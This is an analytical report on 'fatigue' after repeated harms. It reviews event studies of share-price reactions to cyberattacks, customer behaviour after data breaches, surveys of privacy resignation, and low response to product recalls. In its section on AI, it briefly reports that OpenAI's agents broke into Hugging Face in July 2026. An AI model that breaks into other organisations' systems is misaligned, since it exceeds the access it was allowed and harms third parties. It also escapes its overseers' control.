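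But they compare their S&P 500 sample with other researchers' samples, and the S&P 500 consists of very large companies. Acquisti and colleagues had found that, other things equal, a company ten times as large could expect a return about 0.8 percentage points higher on the day of its breach. Gatzlaff and McCullough also found smaller losses at larger companies. A sample drawn only from the S&P 500 would probably have shown a mild reaction in 2005 too.

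### The study of 776 attacks

The largest of these studies, *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025), covers 776 news reports of attacks on American listed companies from 2012 to 2022. It estimates what each share would have returned without the news using the three-factor model, which accounts for the market's movement, the company's size and how cheap its shares are relative to their book value. Shares returned 0.15% less than expected on the day of the news, and 0.30% less over the three days centred on it. The loss over eleven days was not distinguishable from zero.

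They estimated the loss on the day at $309 million per attack by multiplying the companies' average value, $206 billion, by their average return, −0.15%. This method works only if large and small companies lose about the same percentage. If a company worth $400 billion loses nothing and one worth $10 billion loses 0.3%, the average loss is $15 million, but the method gives about $307 million.

When an attack received wide coverage, the smaller half of the companies in this sample lost 0.79% over three days, while the larger half lost only 0.06%. Acquisti and colleagues calculated the loss per breach both ways for their own sample, and got over $140 million with the shortcut but about $10 million working company by company. The $309 million figure is therefore probably far too high.

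Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also split the attacks in several ways, including by whether they happened before or after June 4, 2015. On that day, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, announced a breach that exposed 22.1 million records. They expected this breach to have made investors more alert.

| Comparison | Number of attacks | Abnormal return on the day | Abnormal return over three days |
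|---|---|---|---|
| First attack / repeat attack | 192 / 584 | −0.25% / −0.12% | −0.79% / −0.14% |
| Before / after the OPM breach | 81 / 695 | −0.08% / −0.16% | −0.01% / −0.33% |
| 2012–2019 / 2020–2022 | 543 / 233 | −0.15% / −0.15% | −0.32% / −0.26% |
| Wide / limited news coverage | 547 / 229 | −0.15% / −0.16% | −0.41% / −0.05% |
| More severe / less severe | 18 / 758 | −0.50% / −0.14% | −0.23% / −0.30% |

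At face value, investors reacted more strongly after the OPM breach, which is the opposite of fatigue. But the study tests only whether each group's return differs from zero and doesn't test whether the two groups differ from each other. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces, and researchers usually want it to be at least 2. A rough calculation from the study's figures gives a t-statistic of about 1.8 for the difference between first and repeat attacks over three days, and only about 0.6 for the difference before and after the OPM breach on the day of the news.

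Average stock returns around data breaches were almost the same before and after the start of the pandemic, and identical on the day itself. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali conclude that investors reacted more strongly before the pandemic, because only the earlier result is statistically significant. But the later group is smaller and its returns were more erratic, which makes a reaction of the same size less likely to reach significance.

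The sample also has little to say about serious attacks. All but 18 of the 776 had the lowest of three severity ratings.

A loss of 0.15% is nearly two-thirds smaller than the 0.41% that Acquisti and colleagues found for 2000 to 2006, but the difference does not show that investors have changed. The older figure comes from 79 breaches and is very uncertain, and the t-statistic for the difference is only about 1.2. An even better reason for caution is that two samples from the same decade can show a similar gap. Maréchal and colleagues studied the same years as Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2012 to 2022, with the same three-factor model, but found an average three-day loss of 0.74%, more than twice the earlier pair's 0.30%. Maréchal and colleagues had kept only the first report of each incident and checked the reports by hand, which left 167 incidents at 73 companies.

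### Companies with more than one breach

The gap between first and repeat attacks is the largest in the table. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali explain the gap by suggesting that investors may already have allowed for the risk of further attacks, and that changes in management or policy after a first attack may have restored their confidence.

A third possibility is that the two groups contain different kinds of company. Maréchal and colleagues normally required two months between incidents at the same company, but made exceptions for Meta, Alphabet and Apple because they had so many incidents. Such large companies will be over-represented among repeat victims, and their shares hardly move after an attack anyway.

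Schatz and Bashroush, in *The Impact Of Repeated Data Breach Events On Organisations' Market Value*, avoided this problem by comparing each company's earlier breach with its later one. They found 25 companies with two usable breaches each between 2005 and 2013. Over the five days centred on the news, the average abnormal return was −2.38% for the earlier breach and −0.16% for the later one. Much of the first figure comes from the hotel company Wyndham, whose shares lost an abnormal 22% in February 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis. Without Wyndham, the earlier average is still −1.55%. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, gave a 7.4% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

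This design cannot separate the effect of repeated breaches from changes in investors' reactions over time. Of the earlier breaches, 14 happened in 2007 to 2009, while 20 of the later ones happened in 2010 to 2013. Investors may have become calmer about all breaches over those years, or calmer in general once the financial crisis was over, and either change would produce the same result. Also, the earlier breach was not always the company's first.

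Neither study is conclusive alone. But both find a much smaller reaction to repeat breaches, and they use almost entirely separate data and have different weaknesses, so it is more likely than not that the difference is real.

A smaller loss per incident would affect companies' incentive to invest in safeguards. If the loss falls from 0.79% to 0.14%, a safeguard that prevents a fixed share of incidents keeps its value only if incidents become more than five times as frequent.

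### Two corrections to the statistics

Maréchal and colleagues argue that event studies of cyberattacks have been too confident in their results, for two reasons.

The first is event-induced variance. A simple test of whether an average loss could be due to chance is based on how much the shares vary on ordinary days. But news of a breach can make returns more variable, since some companies lose a lot and others recover at once or even gain. Suppose 100 breaches produce an average return of −0.5%, and the shares typically vary by 2% on an ordinary day. The standard error is 2% divided by the square root of 100, or 0.2%, and the t-statistic is −2.5. If the shares vary by 4% on the day of a breach, the standard error is 0.4% and the t-statistic is only −1.25, so the same average loss is no longer statistically significant.

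The second is cross-correlation. The simple test treats every breach as a separate piece of evidence. If two technology companies announce breaches on the day that technology shares slump for some other reason, both will show a loss, and the test will count one slump twice. With n events whose returns have an average correlation of r, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

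The average correlation in the data of Maréchal and colleagues was only 0.012, but with 100 events even that would shrink a t-statistic by a factor of about 1.5, for example from −2.5 to −1.7.

Maréchal and colleagues found an average three-day loss of 0.84% for a subset of 126 incidents, with an uncorrected t-statistic of −2.58. Correcting for cross-correlation alone changed the t-statistic to −2.10, and correcting for both problems changed it to −1.23. They conclude that cyber incidents as a whole have no statistically significant effect on share prices.

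The correction for cross-correlation may be too strict here because it matters most when many events fall on the same days, and these 126 incidents were spread over almost nine years. The correction for variance does not have this problem. Schatz and Bashroush used the same kind of corrected test and still found a highly significant result for earlier breaches, although Wyndham makes that result hard to rely on.

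These results don't show that investors have stopped caring. The corrections widened the margin of error but left the estimated loss at around 0.8%, close to what Kamiya and others had found, and a loss of that size may well be real. The corrections do undermine the claim that the reaction has declined, because showing a decline requires reliable figures for both the past and the present. Gordon and colleagues, for example, made neither correction. Investors could have behaved the same way in both periods even if an older result was significant under a lenient test and a newer one is not significant under a strict test.

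Maréchal and colleagues also looked directly for a trend by estimating the average effect for each year. In one set of estimates, the average was lowest in 2018, at −1.8%, and slightly positive in 2020. The effect did not steadily rise or fall, and the year explained very little of the variation between incidents.

Only data breaches stood out, with a loss of about 1.3%. The study tested 11 types of incident, and at the lenient threshold it used for some of its results, about one of the 11 would appear significant by chance. But the early studies also found larger losses when confidential data was involved, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

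### The timing of announcements

A company that discovers a data breach usually has some choice about when to tell the public. European law gives it 72 hours to inform the regulator, but it can often wait for a better moment to issue a press release. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz examine whether the stock market's reaction depends on when a company announces a breach. Economists who study company earnings have long investigated whether managers release bad results on Fridays in the hope that fewer investors are paying attention.

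The way companies time their announcements could make investors seem fatigued. Suppose shares fall 0.6% when a company announces a breach on a quiet day and 0.2% when it announces one on a day full of other news. If companies choose busy days for a quarter of their announcements, the average loss is 0.5%. If they learn to choose busy days for three-quarters, the average loss shrinks to 0.3%, even though investors would react as strongly as ever to a breach announced on a quiet day.

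If companies save their worst breaches for busy days, comparing busy days with quiet ones will understate how much timing helps them, because those breaches do more damage than average ones. A longer event window would help to show whether investors react later, once they have had time to read the news, but it would also include more unrelated events that obscure the effect of the breach.

The evidence that publicity matters to investors is mixed. In the study of 776 attacks, those with wide coverage cost firms 0.41% over three days and those with limited coverage cost them 0.05%, but there was no difference on the day itself. Acquisti and colleagues found that coverage by a major newspaper or news agency made no difference. Maréchal and colleagues also found no difference between incidents first reported by Reuters, Twitter and other sources.

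Gatzlaff and McCullough found larger losses at companies that were less forthcoming about the details of a breach. A company that gains by choosing when to disclose a breach can therefore still lose by revealing too little about it.

### Prices and policies in later years

The studies so far cover only days, but Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, followed companies for up to five years after their first publicly disclosed attack. His strict criteria left 58 attacks between 2004 and 2019, and he compared the victims with similar companies in the same industries. In the first few days, the victims' shares lost about 2% relative to those of their peers. On the day of the announcement, trading rose and sellers outnumbered buyers. Google searches about the attack surged, then quickly fell.

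Tosun found no effect on the companies' market value one, three or five years later. But if a typical share drifts 25% away from its expected path in a year, the average for 58 companies has a standard error of about 3.3%, so a permanent loss of 2% could easily go unnoticed. *Market Price Effects of Data Security Breaches* (Morse, Raval and Wingender, 2011) covered breaches over a ten-year period and, unlike Tosun, found that negative abnormal returns persisted for several years.

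The attacked companies in Tosun's sample did change their policies, spending less on research and development and paying lower dividends than their peers for up to five years. Tosun thinks they were saving cash because the attack had made them riskier, and he cites a finding by Kamiya and others that credit ratings deteriorate after an attack. Their chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs than chief executives elsewhere, and their pay held steady while pay at the comparison companies fell. A short dip in the share price can thus accompany years of changed behaviour, though a cut in research spending is not the change safety advocates would want. Tosun did not measure whether the companies became more secure.

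A much cruder comparison by Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, is of interest only because it shows no steady decline in share-price losses after breaches. It tracked the shares of 118 companies for six months after a breach and subtracted the movement of the NASDAQ index. Shares fell 13.4% behind the index after breaches before 2015, finished 4.9% ahead after those from 2015 to 2019, and fell 6.6% behind after those since 2020. Many things besides a breach can move a share price over six months, and the NASDAQ is a poor benchmark for a hospital chain or a bank.

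Comparitech suggests that breach fatigue explains the middle period and that ransomware explains the recent one. Ransomware locks a company's files until the company pays, so the company bears more of the harm. Better studies do not support the ransomware explanation. Gurjar and colleagues examined 44 ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2024 and found no lasting penalty overall, although manufacturers did worse than technology companies. Maréchal and colleagues also found no significant effect of ransomware.

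### What could explain a weaker reaction

The best explanation for the results is that investors learn about individual companies from their breaches. They learn more from a first breach than from a fifth. A breach should also surprise them more at a company with a good reputation for security, and Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that companies with above-average scores for their privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more over three days. Morse and colleagues found that investors punished a breach more heavily when reasonable precautions would have prevented it. Investors can learn more about how a company is run from such a breach than from one that nobody could have stopped. If they had merely grown numb to breaches, they would have no reason to make these distinctions.

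Investors may have become somewhat less sensitive to data breaches in general, but they clearly had not stopped reacting. Companies breached for the first time between 2012 and 2022 still lost 0.79% over three days, after more than a decade of headlines about breaches. If investors had grown numb to all breaches, they should have shrugged off these too. The first-time victims in Tosun's study lost even more, though his strict selection probably left him with the more serious cases.

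When a single company has several breaches, share-price data cannot be used to separate numbness from learning. The learning model described earlier can produce a steep or a gentle decline, depending on how much investors knew at the start, so the size of the decline doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The time between breaches would be more informative, because numbness should wear off during a long gap. The sample of Schatz and Bashroush includes Hancock Fabrics, whose two breaches were about three months apart, and CVS, whose breaches were nearly seven years apart. With several hundred such pairs, a researcher could check whether the second reaction is larger after a longer gap, but the 25 in this sample are too few.

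Share prices don't show what customers think either. Gordon and colleagues suggested that investors worried less about breaches because customers had become less likely to leave. A breach would then cost the company less, and even a fully attentive investor would mark its shares down by less, whether customers had grown numb to breaches or resigned to them.

A changing mix of breaches could also explain part of any decline in investors' reactions. In Acquisti and colleagues' sample, the number of breaches rose from 3 in 2004 to 51 in 2005, which they attribute to a Californian disclosure law rather than to worse security. The average abnormal return on the day was +0.20% for breaches affecting fewer than 100,000 people and −2.66% for those affecting more than 500,000, although there were only nine of these larger breaches. A sample split evenly between the two sizes would average −1.23%.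 If a disclosure law raised the share of small breaches to four-fifths, the average would be −0.37%.

None of these studies measures the ongoing penalty a company faces because investors expect future breaches. The credit ratings that Kamiya and others examined come closest to measuring it. A company whose rating falls pays more to borrow for as long as lenders consider it a greater risk, even if its share price recovered within a week.

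## Customers after data breaches, and resignation about privacy

Investors value a company less after a data breach partly because they expect it to lose customers. Sales and payment records suggest that it does, but only briefly, and in surveys most victims report that they stayed. The company's incentive to improve security depends on why they stayed. A customer who never heard of the breach, one who was happy with the company's apology and one who has given up on privacy would react differently to a safer competitor or a new law, but they all look the same in the sales figures.

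### What customers did

A breach at a hospitality company exposed more than 380 million customer records. Molitor, who studies digital commerce at Fordham University, and his co-authors found that the company's revenue fell after it disclosed the breach and recovered after about two months. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at the affected company with the change over the same period in a group unaffected by the breach.

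Suppose a hotel company's monthly revenue drops from $100 million to $90 million after a breach, while revenue at similar hotels drops from $100 million to $96 million because the holiday season is ending. The season explains $4 million of the company's drop, which leaves $6 million as the estimated loss from the breach. This estimate is accurate only if revenue would have fallen by the same amount in both groups without the breach. It is also wrong if guests who leave the breached company book rooms at the comparison hotels, because that raises revenue there and makes the breach look more costly than it was.

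A company's loss after a breach depends heavily on how long customers stay away. A 6% fall in revenue that lasts two months costs the company 1% of a year's revenue. If the same 6% never came back, the loss would be worth 60% of a year's revenue at a discount rate of 10%.

Customers in India reacted just as briefly. According to *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash payments right after a breach at a food-delivery platform, but the gap had closed three months later. The numbers of customers joining and leaving barely changed. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. Customers could protect their card details by paying in cash and still order from the platform, so the 9% fall probably overstates what the breach cost the company.

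Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) used individual purchase records from a retailer that announced a breach to compare customers whose data had leaked with customers whose data had not. The victims cut their spending significantly. But both groups could have heard the announcement, so the comparison measures only the victims' extra reaction and would miss any loss of trust common to both groups.

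These results show how long customers react to one breach, but not whether they used to react for longer, so they are not evidence of fatigue. Customer pressure after a breach may always have been short-lived.

### What customers remember doing

Ablon, Heaton and colleagues surveyed 2,038 American adults for the research institute RAND between mid-May and June 1, 2015 (*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, 2016). Of these, 998 remembered receiving a notice that their data had been stolen or lost. After the most recent notice, 11% of them stopped dealing with the company, 23% gave it less business, 1% gave it more, and 65% changed nothing.

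Losing 11% of the customers it notified of a breach, and some of the spending of another 23%, would hurt almost any company. Yet Ablon and colleagues concluded that a company which keeps 89% of its customers has little incentive to change. If all customers spend the same and those who cut back do so by half, the company loses more than a fifth of its revenue from the people it notified. The survey probably overstates the loss, because people who left in anger are probably more likely to remember the notice, and "less business" may mean a few weeks of shopping elsewhere. The hotel and payment studies don't suggest such a lasting loss.

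Many of those who stayed were content. In the same survey, 77% were satisfied with how the company had responded. Others had no better alternative. Doctors and insurers are much harder to change than shops, and 27% of people who had lost health information left the company or did less business with it, compared with 37% of those who had lost credit card details. Ablon and colleagues also point out that people who change banks have to give the new bank the same personal information, often without being able to tell whether it is more secure. Switching may then only add another company that can leak their data.

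Of the people who had received a notice in the previous year, 51% had received more than one. Commentators worried that so many notices would desensitise people, and Ablon and colleagues thought this might be happening. But in their survey, 62% of people offered free credit monitoring or similar help by a company said they had accepted, which suggests they were still paying attention. An official at Experian, which sells such services, had put the usual acceptance rate below 10%. Some respondents may have misremembered, but people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to say they had signed up.

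### Breaches that victims never heard about

Ablon and colleagues could ask only about breaches that people remembered. In *Now I'm a bit angry*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) instead looked up participants' email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a public database of leaked accounts, and showed each participant up to three breaches that had exposed their data. A longer version of the paper, *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, adds a second survey six months later.

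The 413 participants lived in the United States, and 73% of them had been in at least one breach. Across 792 cases, participants had not known about the breach in 74%, had known in 18%, and were unsure in the rest. Many of the breached sites were obscure, and in 9% of cases participants were confused because they did not recognise the site or remember having an account there. A breach at a well-known company would be harder to miss, but publicity does not reach everyone. *What breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2021) examined people's web browsing and found that only 16% had visited a page about any of six large, widely publicised security incidents. More people had probably heard of the incidents, because browsing records leave out television and conversation.

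Even victims who learn of a breach may not hold the company responsible. Mayer and colleagues asked the 302 participants with a leaked address why they thought it had happened. Of these, 53% pointed to their own email habits, such as signing up for too many websites, and only 14% correctly blamed something outside their control, such as the company's poor security or the hackers. Customers who blame themselves have little reason to punish the company. The same could happen with chatbots if users blame false answers on their own badly worded questions.

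Six months later, 108 participants came back. They had deleted their account at the breached site in 37 of the 164 cases where they still could. That is 23%, twice the share of RAND's respondents who had left, but a website loses very little when someone closes an old, unused account. Participants had complained to a consumer protection agency in one case out of 195 and taken legal action in one out of 189. Those who had done nothing said they didn't care, had forgotten, felt resigned, or thought the effort outweighed the benefit.

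So resignation was only one of several reasons, and some of the others are easier to fix. A law requiring companies to notify victims promptly and in plain language informs people who did not know about the breach, though it does nothing for people who knew and saw no point in acting.

### How researchers measure resignation

In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little such control. In a telephone survey of about 1,500 American adults who used the internet, 58% agreed with both statements, according to Penn Today's *Penn Study*.

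Seven years later, the share of respondents who were resigned had risen from 58% to 74%. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,014 adults in August and September 2022 for *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*. They mixed the two statements with ten others so that respondents would not guess the purpose. Reissman, in *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, presents the change as a large rise in resignation.

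A gap of 16 points is far too big to be sampling error, but the survey method also changed. The first survey was conducted by telephone, whereas 95% of respondents in the second answered on the web, where people may find it easier to admit to feeling helpless. The wording may have changed too. In the 2023 report the second statement appears in two forms, one with "come to accept" and the other with "come to believe". Many people who believe they have little control would not say they accept it, so the second form should attract more agreement. Resignation probably rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

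In practice, the measure also mainly counts people who feel they have little control, because almost everyone wants control. In 2022, 91% of respondents wanted control and 79% thought they had little, so the share agreeing with both statements must be between 70% and 79%. Feeling that you have little control is not quite the same as having given up. Only 46% agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data, and this figure may be a better guide to how many have stopped trying.

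Years of breaches and tracking had not stopped people from caring what companies knew about them. Only 18% agreed that they don't care what companies learn about them online, and 80% thought that this knowledge could harm them. Trust was low well before then. In a Pew Research Center survey that Ablon and colleagues cite, just 9% of adults were very confident that credit card companies could keep their records secure.

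But they reported this resignation to interviewers who had raised the subject. When Mayer and colleagues asked people an open question about how they felt about a particular breach, 30% of the answers expressed anger or annoyance and only 5% expressed fatigue, mostly by saying that leaks are inevitable. The two studies asked different questions, but it seems that many people will agree they are powerless when a survey suggests it, and that few bring it up themselves.

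### Resignation or a fair trade

Marketers have long argued that people's behaviour shows how much they value privacy. By their reasoning, a shopper who lets a supermarket record her purchases in return for a discount must value the discount more than her privacy. The Indian payments study similarly concludes that customers think convenience outweighs the security risk.

Most Americans reject the principle behind this argument. In the 2015 survey, 91% disagreed that a discount is a fair exchange for collecting information about them without their knowledge. This statement is somewhat loaded, since few people would defend any secret collection. But 71% thought it unfair for a store to monitor what they do online in return for free Wi-Fi, and 55% did not want a store to use the information it has to build a picture of them, even to improve its service. About 4% accepted all three.

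In 2022, 47% of survey respondents said they would give their supermarket personal information for discounts. Of those who said yes, 81% were resigned about privacy and 50% believed in tradeoffs. Turow and colleagues conclude that people who give up their data are far more likely to be resigned than to believe in tradeoffs.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The two groups overlap, because 81% and 50% add up to 131%, so at least 31% of those who accepted the supermarket's offer were resigned and also believed in tradeoffs. And since 74% of all respondents were resigned, we would expect a high share of those who accepted to be resigned. The figures imply that resigned people were more likely to accept the offer and give up their data (about 51% did), but about 34% of everyone else did so too.

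The same survey offers stronger evidence against the marketers' argument, because approving of the bargain in principle hardly predicted who would accept the offer. Of those who accepted, 40% thought it was fine for a store to build a picture of them in order to improve its service, compared with 39% of all respondents.

A person who is resigned about privacy can accept a deal that she thinks is bad. Suppose a shopper would pay $50 a year to keep her purchases private, and the supermarket offers her discounts worth $20 in exchange for her data. She would refuse if that kept her purchases private. But if she thinks refusing has only a one-in-five chance of working, because the store or someone else will probably get the data anyway, then refusing is worth only $10 to her, and she takes the discounts. She accepts because she doubts that refusing would work, so her choice doesn't show that she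 values her privacy at less than $20.

For the same reason, an angry customer may stay with a company after a breach if she expects its competitors to be no safer.

### Whether companies cultivate resignation

Resignation benefits companies that want people's data. In the example, the supermarket can pay $20 for something the shopper values at $50 only because she expects a refusal to fail. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that routine corporate practices encourage this sense of helplessness, and that resignation is a rational response to the surveillance people face. On this view, companies help produce the helplessness they profit from, whether or not anyone there intends to.

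Some survey evidence fits the idea that companies make people resigned by confusing them. In 2022, 73% of respondents said they did not have time to keep up with the ways to control what companies know about them, and companies design most of those controls. But confusion alone doesn't explain resignation. A third of respondents wrongly thought that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information without permission, a mistake that makes people feel safer than they are. More educated respondents were more likely to be resigned, at 84% of those with more than a bachelor's degree compared with 70% of those with a high school education or less. The 2015 survey also found that people who knew more about marketers' methods were more willing to trade data for discounts. People seem to become resigned partly by finding out how little they can do. This supports Draper and Turow's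 view that resignation is rational, but leaves open how much of it companies cause.

A stronger test would follow people before and after a company changed its practices. Yuner Zhu took this approach with Weibo, the Chinese social network, after it began displaying users' locations without giving them a choice. Her study, one of ten articles summarised in the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society's *Special theme in Big Data & Society on Digital Resignation*, examines how prolonged and selective surveillance shapes users' behaviour and fosters cynicism. Because the Chinese state has its own interest in surveillance, the study is limited as evidence about companies elsewhere.

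AI developers could benefit from resignation in the same way. If a developer persuaded the public that every advanced model misbehaves sooner or later, it would lose fewer customers after its own failures without making its models any safer. That claim might be true. Customers would have no reason to switch without evidence that developers differ in safety, such as test results for comparable models.

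### Cynicism and fatigue

*Privacy Cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2016) proposes a different explanation of why worried people keep using online services they distrust. It defines privacy cynicism as an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust towards the way these services handle personal data, which makes protecting oneself seem futile. Cynicism helps people cope, because believing that nothing they did would help spares them the discomfort of doing something they think unwise. The idea draws on focus groups with German internet users in late 2014.

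*Data Capitalism and the User* (2020), by the same three researchers, tested a questionnaire on privacy cynicism in a large German survey and found that the parts of this attitude relate differently to people's concerns, internet skills and protective behaviour. Lutz and Hoffmann, in *Privacy cynicism*, name four parts: mistrust, powerlessness, uncertainty and resignation. The American surveys instead treat resignation as the whole condition and identify it from two answers, so the percentages from the two countries are not comparable. Grant (2021), in a summary of *Data Capitalism and the User*, reports that the German respondents did not consider privacy protection entirely futile.

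Privacy fatigue, a term associated with the researchers Choi, Park and Jung, is closer to the everyday meaning of "fatigue." They borrowed the concept from research on burnout at work and measured it as emotional exhaustion combined with cynicism. An exhausted person might stop reading breach notices even if she thought acting on them would help. Shorter notices or automatic protections would help her more than a wider choice of companies.

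Resignation and cynicism differ most in how customers should respond when a better option appears. If Draper and Turow are right, a resigned customer has judged her options correctly and will judge again when they improve. A cynical customer has adopted the belief that nothing helps so that she can keep using a service she likes. This gives her a motive to keep the belief, so a safer rival may not win her over. Hoffmann and colleagues note that Google and Facebook kept their dominance while more private alternatives, such as the Tor browser and lesser-known search engines, attracted few users. That is consistent with cynicism, but the alternatives were often slower or less useful, so a person who honestly weighed speed against privacy might also have stayed with Google.

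People do respond when they can see that a control works. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a survey of more than 1,000 first-year students in Chicago, who changed their Facebook privacy settings more often over a year. Those settings mainly protect users from other people, such as a stalker or a future employer. A student can check whether a stranger can see her photographs, but she has no comparable way to check what Facebook does with them.

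### Resigned customers as voters

Most of the resigned respondents in the 2022 survey still wanted political action. Of all respondents, 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information, including 53% who said it was very urgent. Since 74% of respondents were resigned, at least 53% must have been both resigned and in the group that called regulation urgent, which is at least about 72% of the resigned.

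Most respondents who were resigned about their own choices as customers therefore also supported a law. These totals do not show whether resignation makes people more or less keen on regulation, because anywhere from 19% to 100% of the non-resigned respondents could have thought it urgent.

Telling an interviewer that a law is urgent takes little effort, so it is a weak sign of how someone will vote, especially in a survey devoted to the misuse of personal data. In the same survey, 30% of respondents wrongly believed that the federal government regulates the kinds of digital information companies collect about individuals, and another 45% did not know whether it does. Voters who think a protection already exists are unlikely to punish a politician for failing to introduce it.

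The legislative record is also mixed. By March 2016, 47 American states had passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has leaked, and all 50 had by the time of the 2022 survey. Efforts to pass a federal law had meanwhile stalled, according to Ablon and colleagues. Laws can pass for many reasons other than public anger, but states added these duties while most customers stayed with breached companies, so legal obligations can expand even when customers are passive.

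The laws that did pass mostly require companies to tell people about a breach, and leave it to those people to act. If victims do not read the notice, or they blame themselves, or they see no better company to move to, the notice puts little pressure on the company. Rules that fine companies for poor security or require particular safeguards do not depend on customers in this way.

### From privacy to AI

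The surveys described here asked about marketers and online services, so their results do not apply directly to AI. The 79% who felt they had little control over marketers were thinking of companies that collect data in the background, often without dealing with people directly. People choose to open a chatbot, and switching to a competitor can take a few minutes. Considering only this difference, resignation should be weaker among chatbot users than among people whom marketers track.

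Other differences, however, suggest that AI failures might drive away fewer customers than data breaches do. The victims of a data breach are usually the company's own customers, and most of them stay anyway. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company. Someone who used ChatGPT to draft letters was not harmed and had no personal reason to leave. Even if she believed that agents were dangerous, she might also believe, correctly, that cancelling one subscription would not make them safer.

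A survey measuring resignation about AI should avoid the weakness of the privacy surveys. Nearly everyone would agree that AI companies should keep their systems under control, so asking about that would reveal little about who is resigned. A more informative survey would ask people whether they think switching products would affect how careful developers are and, separately, whether voting or a new law would. Someone who answers no to the first question and yes to the second is resigned as a customer but not as a citizen. The survey could also offer respondents a choice between their usual chatbot and a slightly more expensive one with a much better safety record. People who are numb to AI failures would keep their usual chatbot, while people who had stayed with it only because they thought all developers were equally careless should be willing to pay at least a little more for the safer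 one.

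## Product recalls and warnings that come too often

Recall fatigue is the claim that people ignore product recalls because there are so many of them. Recalls should be a good place to look for fatigue, because owners have a personal reason to respond to a danger in their own home, and American regulators track how many products companies repair, replace or refund. The figures show that many owners never respond, but there is very little evidence that the number of recalls is the reason.

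### Where the claim comes from

The phrase "recall fatigue" reached a wide audience in the summer of 2010. *Officials worry about consumers lost among the recalls* (Layton, 2010), a Washington Post story, described a month in which McDonald's asked customers to return 12 million Shrek glasses and seven companies recalled 2 million cribs. The law firm Marler Clark's reprint of the story, *Defective Products Leave Consumers with 'Recall Fatigue'* (2010), quotes a Costco food safety manager who called the problem the "Chicken Little syndrome", because people who hear too often that the sky is falling become immune to the message.

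The story's examples show that people fail to respond to recalls, but not that they are tired of them. In 2007 Hasbro recalled a toy oven because 24 children had caught their fingers in its door, and the company received 249 more reports of injuries over the next six months. Some of these may have been older injuries that parents reported after seeing the news. According to the story, some owners don't respond because they never hear about the recall, and others because they don't expect to be hurt. Either can happen the first time a person owns a recalled product.

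Two years later a vice president at Stericycle, a company that provides recall services, warned of recall fatigue in the press. Food Safety News was sceptical in *Complacency, Not Fatigue, The Only Real Recall Danger* (2012), joking that a 19% drop in food recalls in early 2012 had cured it. Richard Raymond, a former head of food safety at the US Department of Agriculture, told the site that the idea had never come up while he was in government. The claim was still being made in Trop's *Don't Ignore That Recall Notice* (2016), which quotes a management researcher who said that the barrage of announcements, especially about cars, leads consumers to ignore important ones.

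In *A Review of Food Recalls in Canada*, Charlebois, Cunningham and colleagues (2019) concluded from an online survey of 1,049 Canadians that recall fatigue was present. Their main evidence was that people knew about recalls in general but remembered few specific ones. When they asked about four recalls, one of them invented, only 3.7% of respondents got all four right. A third claimed to have heard of all four, including the invented one, so some were probably guessing.

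Poor memory is weak evidence of fatigue, and other answers in the survey suggest the opposite. One might expect people who were overwhelmed by notices to overestimate the number of recalls, but 83% of respondents underestimated the number for 2017. Recalls had become more of a concern over the previous five years for 57% of respondents, and only 17% disagreed that they had. The survey did not compare how the same person responded to earlier and later recalls.

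The best-known American survey has the same limitation. *Consumer responses to food recalls* (Hallman, Cuite and Hooker, 2009) reports on interviews with a national sample in August and September 2008. The sample was 1,101 people, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds many consumers ignore food product recalls* (2009). Most said they paid attention to recalls and told others about them, but only about 60% had ever looked for recalled food at home, and more than 10% had eaten food they thought was under recall.

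Hallman and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of invulnerability. Of the people interviewed, 40% thought the food they bought was less likely to be recalled than other people's. They did not seem tired of recall notices, and apparently wanted more of them, provided that the notices concerned food they had bought. Nearly three-quarters wanted personalised recall information on their grocery receipts, and more than 60% wanted it by letter or email.

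### What completion rates measure

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods in the United States, judges a recall by its correction rate, the share of recalled units that the company has refunded, replaced or repaired. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 cases from the 2014 to 2016 financial years. For children's products, the campaign group Kids In Danger reports in *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (2024) that companies had successfully recalled only 22% of the units that were in consumers' hands.

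The two figures cover different products and years, but both could be true of the same recall. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 high chairs, of which 55,000 are still in warehouses and shops. It recovers all of those, plus 22% (9,900) of the 45,000 that parents have already bought. The overall correction rate is then about 65%, even though the company recorded no response from nearly four in five parents.

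Some of those parents may have made their homes safe anyway. Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a literature review for the CPSC, describes a survey about hair dryers lined with asbestos, which several companies had recalled by 1980. Of the owners who found that they had one, 85% stopped using it, though that was only 27 people. Nine threw the dryer away, 13 put it aside, and 5 took up the company's offer. The correction rate among these owners was therefore about 16%, although five times as many had removed the danger. The CPSC said in a report to Congress that the correction rate probably understates how well recall notices work. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has also warned that this measure alone may not give an accurate picture.

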